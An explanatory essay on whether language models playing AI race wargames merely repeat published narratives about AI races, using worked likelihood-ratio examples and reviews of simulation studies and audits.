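# Do language-model players in AI race games repeat what has been written about AI races?

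## What are simulated players, and why use them to test models of AI races?

A simulated player is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that chooses the moves of a person, company or state in a game. Researchers have had such players act as national leaders in nuclear crises, as the great powers in the board game Diplomacy, and more recently as companies competing to build advanced AI. The games about AI companies are relevant to race models, which are formal models, usually game-theoretic, of how rivals trade safety against speed in developing AI. Economists and game theorists have written these models but have very little data to test them with. The real race will happen only once, and nobody can rerun it with a smaller prize or a more trusting rival. Anyone can rerun a game, so someone might have simulated players play one and count it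 in a race model's favor when they behave as the model predicts.

### What a race model contains

In one kind of race game, two companies are building the same technology. In each period, a company either works carefully or cuts corners. Cutting corners speeds up its progress, and whoever is ahead at the end takes the prize, but each shortcut adds to the chance of a failure that wipes out the winner's gains. Both companies might be happy to go slowly together, but neither wants to do so alone. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game of this kind that people had played before.

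*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the policy research organization RAND, models the race mathematically, with countries in place of companies. Two countries simultaneously make a single choice between a Baseline strategy and an Accelerated one that moves resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country then develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically or militarily important work. That country receives a payoff A and the other receives B. If both made the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerated, the slower country's chance drops to x, less than one half. If either accelerated, both lose an amount c, which stands for shared catastrophes such as an uncontrolled AI or a war between great powers.

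If the rival goes slowly, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. If the rival accelerates, both countries lose c regardless, so the country may as well accelerate too, provided that being first is worth more than being second. The outcome therefore depends on whether (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 2 before the cost. One country's expected payoffs are then:

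| Shared cost | Both Baseline | Accelerates alone | Baseline while rival accelerates | Both Accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

With the low cost, accelerating is better for a country whatever the other chooses (7 beats 6, and 5 beats 3). Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by both showing restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With the high cost, a country that expects restraint does best to show restraint, but a country that expects acceleration still does best to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game. Both countries may show restraint or both may accelerate, depending on what each expects of the other.

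A repeated version adds time. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress: C each if both go slowly, F for a country that speeds up alone, D each if both speed up. For countries that fix a strategy and stay with it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

When AGI is unlikely in any given round, p is close to 1, so the bracketed term matters less and the choice depends mainly on the interim returns. If countries can also punish a defector by accelerating in every later round, then C exceeding D is enough to sustain cooperation when p is high enough.

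The prediction is that countries race when the gain from being first outweighs the shared cost, and that restraint becomes possible once the cost exceeds the gain. A proper test would change the cost, or the players' beliefs about it, and check whether their choices change too. It would also have to keep to some strong assumptions, including that both countries hold the same view of the risks and rewards and that governments steer their companies.

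Other race models use different variables. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model in 2016, in which teams' precautions depend on their capability, their enmity and what they know about each other. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a model of competition among firms by economists at the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt. Among other policies, the economists favor limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have room for safety work.

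### Games with people

People played AI race games in person before language models could play them. In Intelligence Rising, which began as a free-form role-play in 2018, four teams represent two states and two technology companies. Each turn, a team writes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort across a technology tree, a chart of which AI advances depend on which. Teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep moves secret. A facilitator then resolves all the moves at once and narrates the result. At the end, a dice roll typically helps determine whether the most advanced AI is safe.

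Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, looked back on 43 of these games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. A race generally developed between the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams tended to sort themselves into an American and a Chinese bloc. These findings are the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game, ran it and wrote it up. They acknowledge pushing the stories in particular directions, knowingly or not. The players also brought prior ideas about AI, since at least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of the field.

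RAND's Day After AGI exercises are much lighter. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session for ten to 16 people. In the reported runs, participants play the senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The group faces a prepared crisis over two turns, discusses courses of action and recommends one to the President. Smith and colleagues argue that gaming suits a problem like AGI because analysts do not yet know which factors matter or how they are connected.

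One of the scenarios, Two Moonshots, is about a race. In the first turn, participants receive intelligence reports of a $200 billion Chinese program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. Over six runs, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, found that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, while those who stressed safety risks were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China. This is roughly the trade-off between A − B and c in RAND's race model. The match is loose, since a discussion yields no number for either quantity. The exercises and the race model also come from the same RAND initiative on the geopolitics of AGI.

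### A language model in the player's seat

To replace a person with a language model, a researcher writes a program that runs the same loop every turn. The program assembles a prompt, the text the model receives, which contains the player's identity, the rules, the current state of the game, and a record of earlier turns. The record is needed because the model retains nothing between requests. The model replies in text, the program extracts a move from the reply, and an adjudicator works out the consequences, which go into the next prompt. Many designs also include a persona prompt, which tells the player that it is, for example, a cautious executive or a hawkish minister.

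Studies differ in the actions they allow players. Pham and colleagues offer only two, Safe and Unsafe. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and choose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The players see these options as verbal descriptions without numbers. Each turn, a player reflects on the situation, forecasts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match. Payne also makes the players' memories fade so that recent turns weigh more, but major betrayals stay vivid however old they are.

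*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduces Snow Globe, a system for open-ended games. The player reads the game's history and its persona, then writes what it would do in free text instead of choosing from a menu of actions.

The adjudicator matters as much as the menu of moves. In the game of Pham and colleagues, ordinary software calculates progress and payoffs, so a player's arithmetic errors can lead to bad choices but can't corrupt the score. In Snow Globe, a language model does this job. It receives the players' plans and is asked to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" and include unexpected consequences. Hogan and Brennen acknowledge that this depends on the same inventiveness that people criticize as hallucination in other uses. An open-source simulation of the AGI race also uses language models as both players and judges. In games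 like these, whatever the language model has absorbed about how crises unfold can influence both the players' moves and the world's reactions.

### Why researchers want them

One reason to use simulated players is that they cost far less than human ones. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of a typical analytical wargame at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. The most desirable human players are also overbooked or, in the case of Chinese or Russian nationals with government ties, nearly impossible to get. By comparison, the experiments in *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game played in text, ran 4,670 games for $15,734, or about $3.40 a game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) puts a complete game of Diplomacy by a small language model at about $1. For a simpler question game, *Playing log(N)-Questions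 over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) lists costs between $0.24 and $1.77 depending on the language model, though time was a tighter limit than money, since the slowest model needed 25 hours for 68 games. None of these games is as rich as an afternoon of Intelligence Rising.

Games with simulated players are quick to run, so researchers can repeat them many times. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising needed almost four years for their 43 games. Hogan and Brennen took under a minute to simulate a tabletop exercise that takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) describes a team that expects to cut the time needed to plan and run a military wargame from months to as little as a few days. With many runs, a researcher can change one rule and see whether the distribution of outcomes shifts. The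 simulated player can also meet the same crisis again with no memory of the first time, which no human participant can do. However, a thousand games played by one language model sample only that model's habits, and they don't show how much real decision-makers would differ.

Simulated players can also leave a written record of their reasoning. Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns, roughly three times the length of the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Historians would like to have such a record for real crises. Payne treats it as an open question whether the written reasons produced the moves or merely accompanied them.

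### What the players may have read

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, a neural network adjusts its internal numbers to get better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text, called its training data, much of which comes from the internet. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explains that after training on roughly an internet's worth of text, the network has vast knowledge and can role-play as arbitrary authors, because doing so helps it predict their text. Game designers rely on this role-playing when they tell a model that it is a minister. In post-training, developers train the network further to follow instructions and behave as they want, such as by being helpful and refusing dangerous requests. A model's cautious move in a game could therefore come from the text it learned to predict or from its post-training.

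The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data. A language model with a cutoff in January 2025 cannot have learned in training about a scenario published that April, though a prompt or a web search could still supply it. Developers rarely list what they trained on, so for most works an outsider can establish only that they were public before the cutoff and perhaps that they were widely quoted.

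Published narratives about arms races begin with Cold War strategy, including Thomas Schelling's work on commitment and threats, Herman Kahn's ladder of escalation, and Robert Jervis's account of how defensive steps frighten a rival into arming. The race models and reports of earlier games are also public. In March 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* retold the Intelligence Rising findings for a general audience, including the one about companies neglecting safety in private. Fiction such as the Terminator films has spread the idea of catastrophic AI much more widely than any of these. Dissenting texts include *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay that disputes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that a safety treaty is a fanciful hope.

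*AI 2027*, from April 2025, is the most detailed story of this kind. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI to speed up its own research while competing with domestic rivals and with China's DeepCent. Chinese intelligence plans to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. The story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and it now provides the starting point for another, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project offers to outside groups (*About Us*). That exercise begins in the scenario's April 2027, after the weights have been stolen. Its designers have run it more than 30 times, and players have included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. A 2026 sequel, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, has three American companies and one Chinese company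 in the race.

A simulated player that accelerates in an AI race game may be responding to the game's payoffs, or it may be continuing a story it saw many times in training, in which rivals accelerate. The second kind of play is an echo, meaning that it follows from what the language model has read about such situations rather than from the incentives and events of the game. A race model and the players that seem to confirm it may both draw on the same texts, in which case their agreement would be poor evidence about what companies and governments will do.

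## When does agreement between players and a race model count as evidence?

Suppose a race model predicts that two rivals will accelerate, and two simulated players then accelerate. How much this supports the model depends on how likely the players were to accelerate even if the model were wrong. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio well above 1 is good evidence for the hypothesis. A ratio of 1 means the result was equally likely either way, so it isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis.

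Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised this problem for simulations of social life in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They were responding to an experiment in which language models played in pairs, earned points for choosing the same word, and eventually settled on a shared word across a whole population. The experimenters interpreted this as the emergence of a social convention. Barrie and Törnberg replied that the players might have recognized a coordination game and played it the way research describes. The moves would look the same in either case, and a test of a race model has the same difficulty.

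### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, an observer initially gives a 50% chance to the hypothesis that companies and governments respond to their incentives as the race model describes. Independent players, whose moves come from the game and not from texts about AI races, match the model's prediction with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. One match has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and raises the observer's probability from 50% to 73%.

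This assumes that independent language models tend to act as real decision-makers would. If they don't, the two probabilities are the same, and even a player that had never read about AI races would be useless as a test of the race model.

Now add a probability e that the players have absorbed the model's story and act it out in every run. Such players match the prediction every time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio for n matches in a row becomes

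[e + (1 − e) × 0.8ⁿ] / [e + (1 − e) × 0.3ⁿ].

If e is 0.9, one match has a ratio of 0.98/0.93 and raises the observer's confidence in the race model from 50% to 51%. Ten matches in a row raise it from 50% to 50.3%. The table gives the final confidence for several values of e.

| Probability of an echo (e) | After 1 match | After 3 matches | After 10 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.7% | 95.0% | over 99.9% |
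| 0.1 | 68.9% | 81.9% | 66.3% |
| 0.5 | 58.1% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.3% | 50.3% |

Except in the top row, ten matches are weaker evidence than three. Even if the hypothesis were true, independent players would match ten times in a row only about 11% of the time, while echoing players always would, so a long streak suggests that the players are echoing. With e at 0.9, the probability that they are echoing rises to 94% after one match and 99.4% after ten. As n grows, 0.8ⁿ and 0.3ⁿ both shrink toward zero, and the ratio approaches e/e, which is 1. This happens for any e above zero, even with imperfect echoes, as long as echoing players match more often than independent players would if the hypothesis were true.

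Running more games with the same language model cannot remove an echo of what has been written about AI races, because every run shares the same training. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares repeated runs to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where a hundred weighings give a very precise wrong answer. Even the top row of the table overstates the evidence, because it counts each run of the same model as independent evidence.

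League and Dawson recommend varying the model version, the vendor and the instructions, which can expose the quirks of a particular product. These variations are less useful for detecting whether models repeat what has been written about AI races, because developers train on much of the same public text. Models from four companies may all have learned the same story. To find a shared bias, a researcher has to compare the models with something outside them, such as records of people playing the same game.

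High agreement can mislead even when nobody has shown that the players remember anything. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers justify using language models in place of human subjects, cites a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments by Cui and colleagues. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If a significant simulated effect counts as a match, the likelihood ratio is roughly 0.81/0.83, or about 1. This is only a rough illustration, because the two maximums may belong to different language models, but it shows why a researcher needs both percentages.

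Hullman and colleagues also describe when success on known experiments would predict success on new ones. One condition is that the language model has not trained on any scenario from the population the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. In a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human subjects, only one had tested the models' predictions on new scenarios.

### When the players disagree with the model

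Unlike agreement, a mismatch is equally strong evidence whether or not the players might be echoing the model. Players who echo the model always match it, so any mismatch must come from independent players. The probability of a mismatch is (1 − e) × 0.2 if the hypothesis is true and (1 − e) × 0.7 if it is false. The factor (1 − e) cancels, leaving a ratio of 2/7, and the observer's probability falls from 50% to 22%, just as it would with players known to be independent. Mismatches only become rarer as an echo becomes more likely.

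This assumes that echoing players always repeat the race model's own story. Published narratives include other stories, such as the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*. Suppose echoing players follow a different narrative in a fifth of cases and e is 0.9. The probability of a mismatch is then 0.20 if the hypothesis is true and 0.25 if it is false, so the observer's confidence in the hypothesis only drops to 44%. Players may also depart from a prediction because post-training made them cautious or because they misread the payoffs. Pham and colleagues test whether players can follow their AI race game before interpreting any moves. They use theory only as a qualitative benchmark and do not treat similar overall rates of unsafe play as enough evidence of similar behavior.

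Assuming that echoes are perfect also has an odd result. Nine matches and one mismatch would be far better evidence for the race model than ten matches, because the mismatch would prove that the players were independent. The observer's confidence in the model would rise above 99.9%. If echoing players instead matched 95% of the time, the same record would leave that confidence at about 52%. Nobody knows how faithfully language models echo, so a researcher can't treat a few mismatches as proof that the other moves were independent.

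*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) shows how a mismatch between players and theory can lose its value as evidence. Its game has a user who trusts an AI system or doesn't, a developer who follows safety rules or doesn't, and a regulator who enforces the rules or doesn't. GPT-4o plays all three roles in some games and Mistral Large plays them in others. When users cannot see the regulator's reputation, the theory usually predicts that they will trust the system while developers break the rules and regulators don't enforce them. In single-round games, however, the users played by GPT-4o mostly withheld trust.

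Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's departure from the theory may reflect its training on recent real-world data, in which people trust AI only partially. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's play moved closer to the theory, and they infer that repetition smoothed out the effect of the data. They therefore attribute agreement to the payoffs and disagreement to the training, which means that no result could count against the theory. This is harmless for their purpose, since they were using the theory to validate and interpret the players, and they call their explanations hypotheses. But citing those players as support for the theory would be circular, because the theory was used to validate them. Hullman and colleagues list several other studies that treat agreement with economic theory as a sign that a language model is a good substitute for people.

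Buscemi and colleagues also argue that their game is not standard in the literature, so the language models had no data from which to learn it. The players are therefore unlikely to have remembered an answer, but they could still be repeating what has been written about similar situations, because a player can recognize a situation without having seen the payoff table. News coverage of lax developers and wary users would be enough for that, and Buscemi and colleagues give a similar explanation for the mismatch.

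*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), by the same researchers, adds the media as a fourth player. According to its abstract, both the mathematical analysis and the simulations reveal conditions for trustworthy AI. These are not two independent pieces of evidence, because the simulated players received their payoffs from the mathematical model. Such simulations can test how players choose given those payoffs, but not whether real regulators or companies have them, which is what many disputes about AI races are about.

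### Results that a story would not produce

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer Barrie and Törnberg's criticism of their experiments by arguing that recognizing a game need not determine how a language model plays it. They chose a game in which all the words are equally good, so no published finding indicates which one should win. They also point to results that a memorized script would not produce. Small committed minorities could overturn an established word, although the standard advice in a coordination game is to stay with whatever works. Populations of Llama 3.1 players sometimes abandoned an established word even without a committed minority.

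The minority result is the weaker evidence of the two, because published experiments with people had already found such tipping points. The spontaneous switching is harder to explain as repetition of earlier writing, because it occurred with Llama 3.1 but not uniformly across the other language models, and because a player following the textbook strategy would have kept the winning word.

This defense is less helpful to anyone testing a race model. Flint Ashery and colleagues themselves worry about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. How people play this game is well known, and when the researchers informally asked language models about their choices in it, most said they had relied on the existing literature. AI race games are closer to this case than to the word game, because published narratives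 describe what the rivals are expected to do.

A researcher could look for predictions of the race model that don't appear in stories about AI races. With the invented payoffs used earlier for RAND's model, a country that expects its rival to show restraint should stop accelerating once the shared cost exceeds 2, a threshold that no such story mentions. A player that accelerates whatever the shared cost is probably not responding to the payoffs, and one that switches near 2 probably is. But the second player may just have solved the game. According to Hullman and colleagues, studies often find that language models follow theoretical predictions more closely than people do. A player that calculates correctly isn't repeating what has been written about AI races, but its choices show only that a language model can do game theory.

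### A race simulation that resembled earlier games with people

Agreement of this kind comes up in the open-source simulation of the AGI race published in 2026. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. They compete for computing power, capital and influence, and each turn represents a year. The players write out their reasoning, can send each other short messages, and choose up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying their government or reducing a competitor's influence. Panels of Claude, GPT and Gemini review the moves, score the results and adjust the values of the United States and China.

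After the designers described the project online, a commenter asked whether they had drawn on formal race models and whether the players behaved like the people in Intelligence Rising. The designers said they had not referred to the race models the commenter listed, and that Payne's nuclear crisis games had influenced the race mechanics most. But they said they had seen behavior similar to that in the Intelligence Rising paper, including concentrated power over AI, governments and publics that lag behind the technology, several winners instead of one, blocs along national lines, and destabilizing races.

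They offered this as an observation in reply to a question and did not claim that it validated anything. They had run dozens of games, each only three turns long, and said these could not support claims about long-term equilibrium. They planned to do more runs and proper statistical analysis.

The Intelligence Rising findings were already public, so the players' training data may have described the behavior they then displayed. Published texts could also have influenced the starting values of the countries and companies, since the designers got these values from a language model and then adjusted some by hand. Others could easily cite the resemblance as confirmation despite these possible influences.

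The rules also explain part of the resemblance. Each company in the simulation inherits its home country's values and is kept close to them, which makes national blocs likely whatever the players have read. Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly say they designed Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead unless governments take the initiative. When the designers of both games start from similar assumptions, similar results are weak evidence for those assumptions, even if the players are people.

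DeepSeek's player consistently moved toward more transparency and democracy, against the values it had been assigned. This doesn't fit the usual picture of a secretive Chinese rival, so it deserves more attention than the results that do. The designers speculate that China might benefit if the United States slowed down to focus on alignment, so the player may have been responding to incentives. They also suggest that the simulation itself may encourage alignment, and the players' scores do depend partly on how aligned the judges consider them. DeepSeek's post-training is another possible cause. A few runs without the alignment score would help separate these explanations.

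### What kind of text the players repeat

When players agree with a race model because they are repeating texts, the strength of that agreement as evidence depends on which texts they repeat. Some texts record what people did, such as transcripts of crisis deliberations or results from games with human players. If people race in the conditions a race model describes, these records will tend to show it, and a language model that repeats them provides some information about people.

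Suppose, in the worked example, that echoing players follow a record of human behavior, and therefore match the prediction with probability 0.7 if the hypothesis is true and 0.4 if it is false. With e still at 0.9, one match raises the observer from 50% to about 65%. Ten matches leave the observer at 64%, because echoing players follow the same record in all ten runs, and a researcher could have learned as much by reading it. If the record had already shaped the race model or the observer's initial 50%, counting the match would count the same evidence twice.

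Agreement is weaker evidence when the player learned from texts that state a theory. A player that has learned from Schelling that commitment wins contests, or from a race model that rivals cut corners, can only repeat the theorist's conclusion. Stories such as *AI 2027* or the Terminator films don't record choices anyone actually made in an AI race. A careful scenario contains a forecast, which may be well informed, but a simulated player that repeats it provides no better evidence than the forecast itself.

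Many works mix all of these. The Intelligence Rising paper records human play, but many players came by word of mouth from circles already interested in AI risk, and facilitators filled in documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The designers also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, partly to persuade players that real progress might surprise them. If a language model has learned from this paper that companies race, that lesson reflects how people behave, what the designers assumed, and how facilitators narrate a game.

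Accurate records can still give a distorted picture because only some of them are public. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that states publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and few of those conversations reach the training data. AI companies and governments may likewise reveal more about their ambitions than about their hesitations. If so, the texts would make racing look more natural than it seems to the people involved.

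### Why an echo may not be a fault

People learn from texts too. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcomes that theory predicts, and call this a human form of data leakage. They also cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that the concepts of social science become part of the practices they describe and change those practices. An executive who has read *AI 2027*, or a minister trained in deterrence theory, may follow the same story as a simulated player. A player that repeats what it has read could then predict real behavior better than one that considers only the payoffs.

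Given this reply, researchers can still use simulated players to study the influence of published narratives. The players could show which moves the literature makes seem natural, which options it leaves out, and what a well-read group of officials might do by default. Researchers would still need to check the answers against people, who have interests and private information that no training data contains, and who may not believe what they read.

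The reply does not work when the test is meant to show why rivals race. In RAND's race model, raising the shared cost from 1 to 3 makes mutual restraint possible, but leaders who were following a story might keep accelerating at either cost. Both explanations predict a race today. They differ on whether stronger evidence of catastrophic risk would slow it down, which is what a policymaker would want to know.

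Simulated players may also be worth studying for their own sake, but this has caused a dispute about what a wargame is. Panda and Reddie, who study nuclear escalation or wargaming with human players, call it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by language models as wargames. They see a wargame as a method for studying human judgment under pressure. Players bring professional knowledge and attitudes to risk that might never come out in an interview, and the discussion afterward reveals why they made their choices. Games between language models instead provide data about language models. Panda and Reddie would rather use the models to write scenarios, advise human players and analyze transcripts.

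League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, agree that all-model games reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight a war. But they want to widen the definition to cover the cognition of any decision-maker, not just humans, because they think teams of people and AI systems will plausibly make future strategic decisions. On this view, a model's tendency to repeat what has been written is one of the things to measure. In a set of their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened in the game. This doesn't help us understand Napoleon, but it would matter a great deal to a government whose AI adviser recited history during a new crisis.

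The two sides are closer than the argument over the word suggests. Neither gives any reason to accept agreement between simulated players and a race model as evidence about governments run by people. League and Dawson rescue a different set of questions, in which the language model is itself the subject. A researcher can ask what a given model would advise a company that is considering a delay for safety testing, whether the advice changes when the risk does, and whether models from rival developers give the same advice. (What causes escalation in the nuclear games is a separate dispute between the same authors.)

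The last of these questions bears on the race models. When the shared harm from racing is high, each side in RAND's model does best to accelerate only if it expects the other to. If both sides consulted advisers that had learned from the same stories to expect acceleration, both might accelerate when they would have preferred mutual restraint, and the repeated stories would have helped cause the race they described. This chain is hypothetical, and the step from advice to action is its least certain part. A minister can question or ignore an adviser, while a simulated player's answer automatically becomes the country's move. League and Dawson therefore want to study how teams use the advice as well as the advice itself, which requires games with human players.

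For researchers who still want to study human behavior, Hullman and colleagues describe a more modest use of simulation, as a first step before testing on people. Simulated players can reveal that a rule is confusing, or help researchers choose which of many versions of a race game is worth paying people to play. If the models repeat what has been written about AI races, this does less damage here because researchers draw no conclusions about people from the simulated results. The repetition can still bias the choice by making versions that follow a familiar story look the most promising.

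## Do models recognise the game, and does what they have read change how they act?

A model can recognise a game from its training data and still base its moves on the numbers the game gives it. It can also be influenced by Cold War writing that it never mentions. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for recognition and influence, and they have collected far more on recognition.

### Asking models to name the experiment

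In a recognition test, researchers give a language model the instructions for a game and ask what experiment they come from and how the game will turn out. Barrie and Törnberg ran one on the word game they had criticized, giving the instructions to 14 models ten times each. They asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and gave the best move, but they were less reliable in predicting that everyone would settle on one word.

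*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) extends this test to the whole field of social simulations with language models. It audits 576 studies in 350 papers from December 2022 to May 2026, checking each study against six principles. The percentages below exclude studies that reported too little to judge.

| Principle | What it asks of a simulation | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Players have different backgrounds or traits | 85.4% |
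| Interaction | Players respond to each other, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Players keep and update a memory between rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Instructions do not push players toward the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Players cannot tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with human data, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

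Only 14 studies met all six principles, and 91.1% clearly broke at least one. The low score for Realism is a reason to watch for circular checks, because a study can fail that principle by comparing its results only with a mathematical model.

To test Unawareness, the auditors gave the instructions to six models from 2026: GPT-5.6-Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8 and Kimi-K3. A model counted as recognizing an experiment if it named the social phenomenon and described its mechanism correctly, as judged by three language models. The six models recognized the experiment in 65.2% of cases. Gemini did so most often (72%) and Claude least often (about 60%).

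Older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, had recognized 50.8% in a pilot review of 39 papers. The auditors conclude that the problem gets worse as models improve. This is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of studies, so differences between the experiments may explain part of the increase.

Models failed to recognise the game in about 16% of cases for strategic games, 5% for bargaining games such as the ultimatum game, 46% for negotiations and 75% for open-ended societies of agents. The audit has no separate category for AI race games. A game with two companies, two moves and a payoff table looks like the strategic games that models usually recognise, while a long role-play in free text is more like the negotiations. In both kinds, players are usually told that the game is about an AI race, so a useful recognition test would ask what the players are expected to do,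 not just what the game is about.

### What happened when the auditors reran five experiments

The same six models also judged whether a study's instructions steered players toward the result, and they flagged 50.6% of prompts. This figure is less reliable than the recognition rate. GPT-5.6 flagged 72% of the prompts and Gemini only 27%. On 33 simulations that people also judged, the models' average agreement with them was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models often flagged personality descriptions that the human judges considered legitimate. But many papers published only part of their prompts, and the unpublished parts could contain more steering.

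Some of the steering was blatant. In a simulation of how fake news spreads, the researchers told players to show confirmation bias, then reported that beliefs converged as they do among people. When the auditors deleted that instruction, the share of players who believed the fake news at the end fell from 56% to 33%. In a version of the telephone game, players were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible." Without that instruction, the message decayed faster, at a rate the auditors could not distinguish statistically from the rate when players were told to be inaccurate.

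The other three reruns also changed how much players could tell about the experiment. In a study of herd behavior, the original prompt listed how many other players had chosen each answer. When players had to work this out from conversation, they switched to the group's answer less often. In a study of growing social networks, newcomers originally saw how many friends everyone had. When the auditors replaced these counts with conversations, the network kept its original shape, with a few very popular members and many with few friends. This was the only one of the five results that held under stricter rules.

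The remaining rerun, the most relevant to echoes, concerned Heider's balance theory, which predicts that relationships among three people settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. The original prompt told each player who liked whom, and players often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning before choosing. When the auditors gave the players personalities and made them infer the relationships from group conversation, balanced outcomes fell from 61% to 34%.

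In this experiment, players had recognized a theory, mentioned it and acted on it. But the new design also gave them less information, and a player who doesn't know that two others are enemies can't take sides between them. Some players did notice that two of their friends disliked each other but kept both friendships, which is better evidence that the theory had guided the earlier play. The auditors ran this experiment with Llama 3 70B, the fake news and telephone experiments with GPT-3.5, and the herd experiment with GPT-4o mini. All three models are much weaker than those used in the recognition test.

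### Why recognition does not prove an echo

A capable model can pass a recognition test without remembering the game. Given the rules of a new game, it may work out that both sides will defect and note that this resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Better reasoning of this kind could explain part of the rise in recognition. Researchers also ask the model to look for a match during the test, but not during play.

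Even a model that remembers the game may not use what it knows. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated Barrie and Törnberg's test, but asked how many players there were instead of where the game would end up. Every model answered that it faced a single opponent, but each round actually paired it with a player from a larger population. The models recommended keeping any word that had worked once, which would have left different pairs stuck on different words. The populations still agreed on a single word, so the players must have departed from that strategy. Flint Ashery and colleagues also point out that a prompt may override what a model has learned, though they admit this is hard to test conclusively.

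Models sometimes play differently from the published findings they would be expected to repeat. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed, which fits the textbook result that repeated contact supports cooperation. Most of the language models showed no such drop, and Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, so these models weren't reproducing how people behave.

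Models do sometimes play as textbook game theory predicts. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini in a repeated security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself threaten the other. When players knew which round would be the last, every game ended in conflict. In theory, players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. A player could have worked through those steps or remembered the conclusion.

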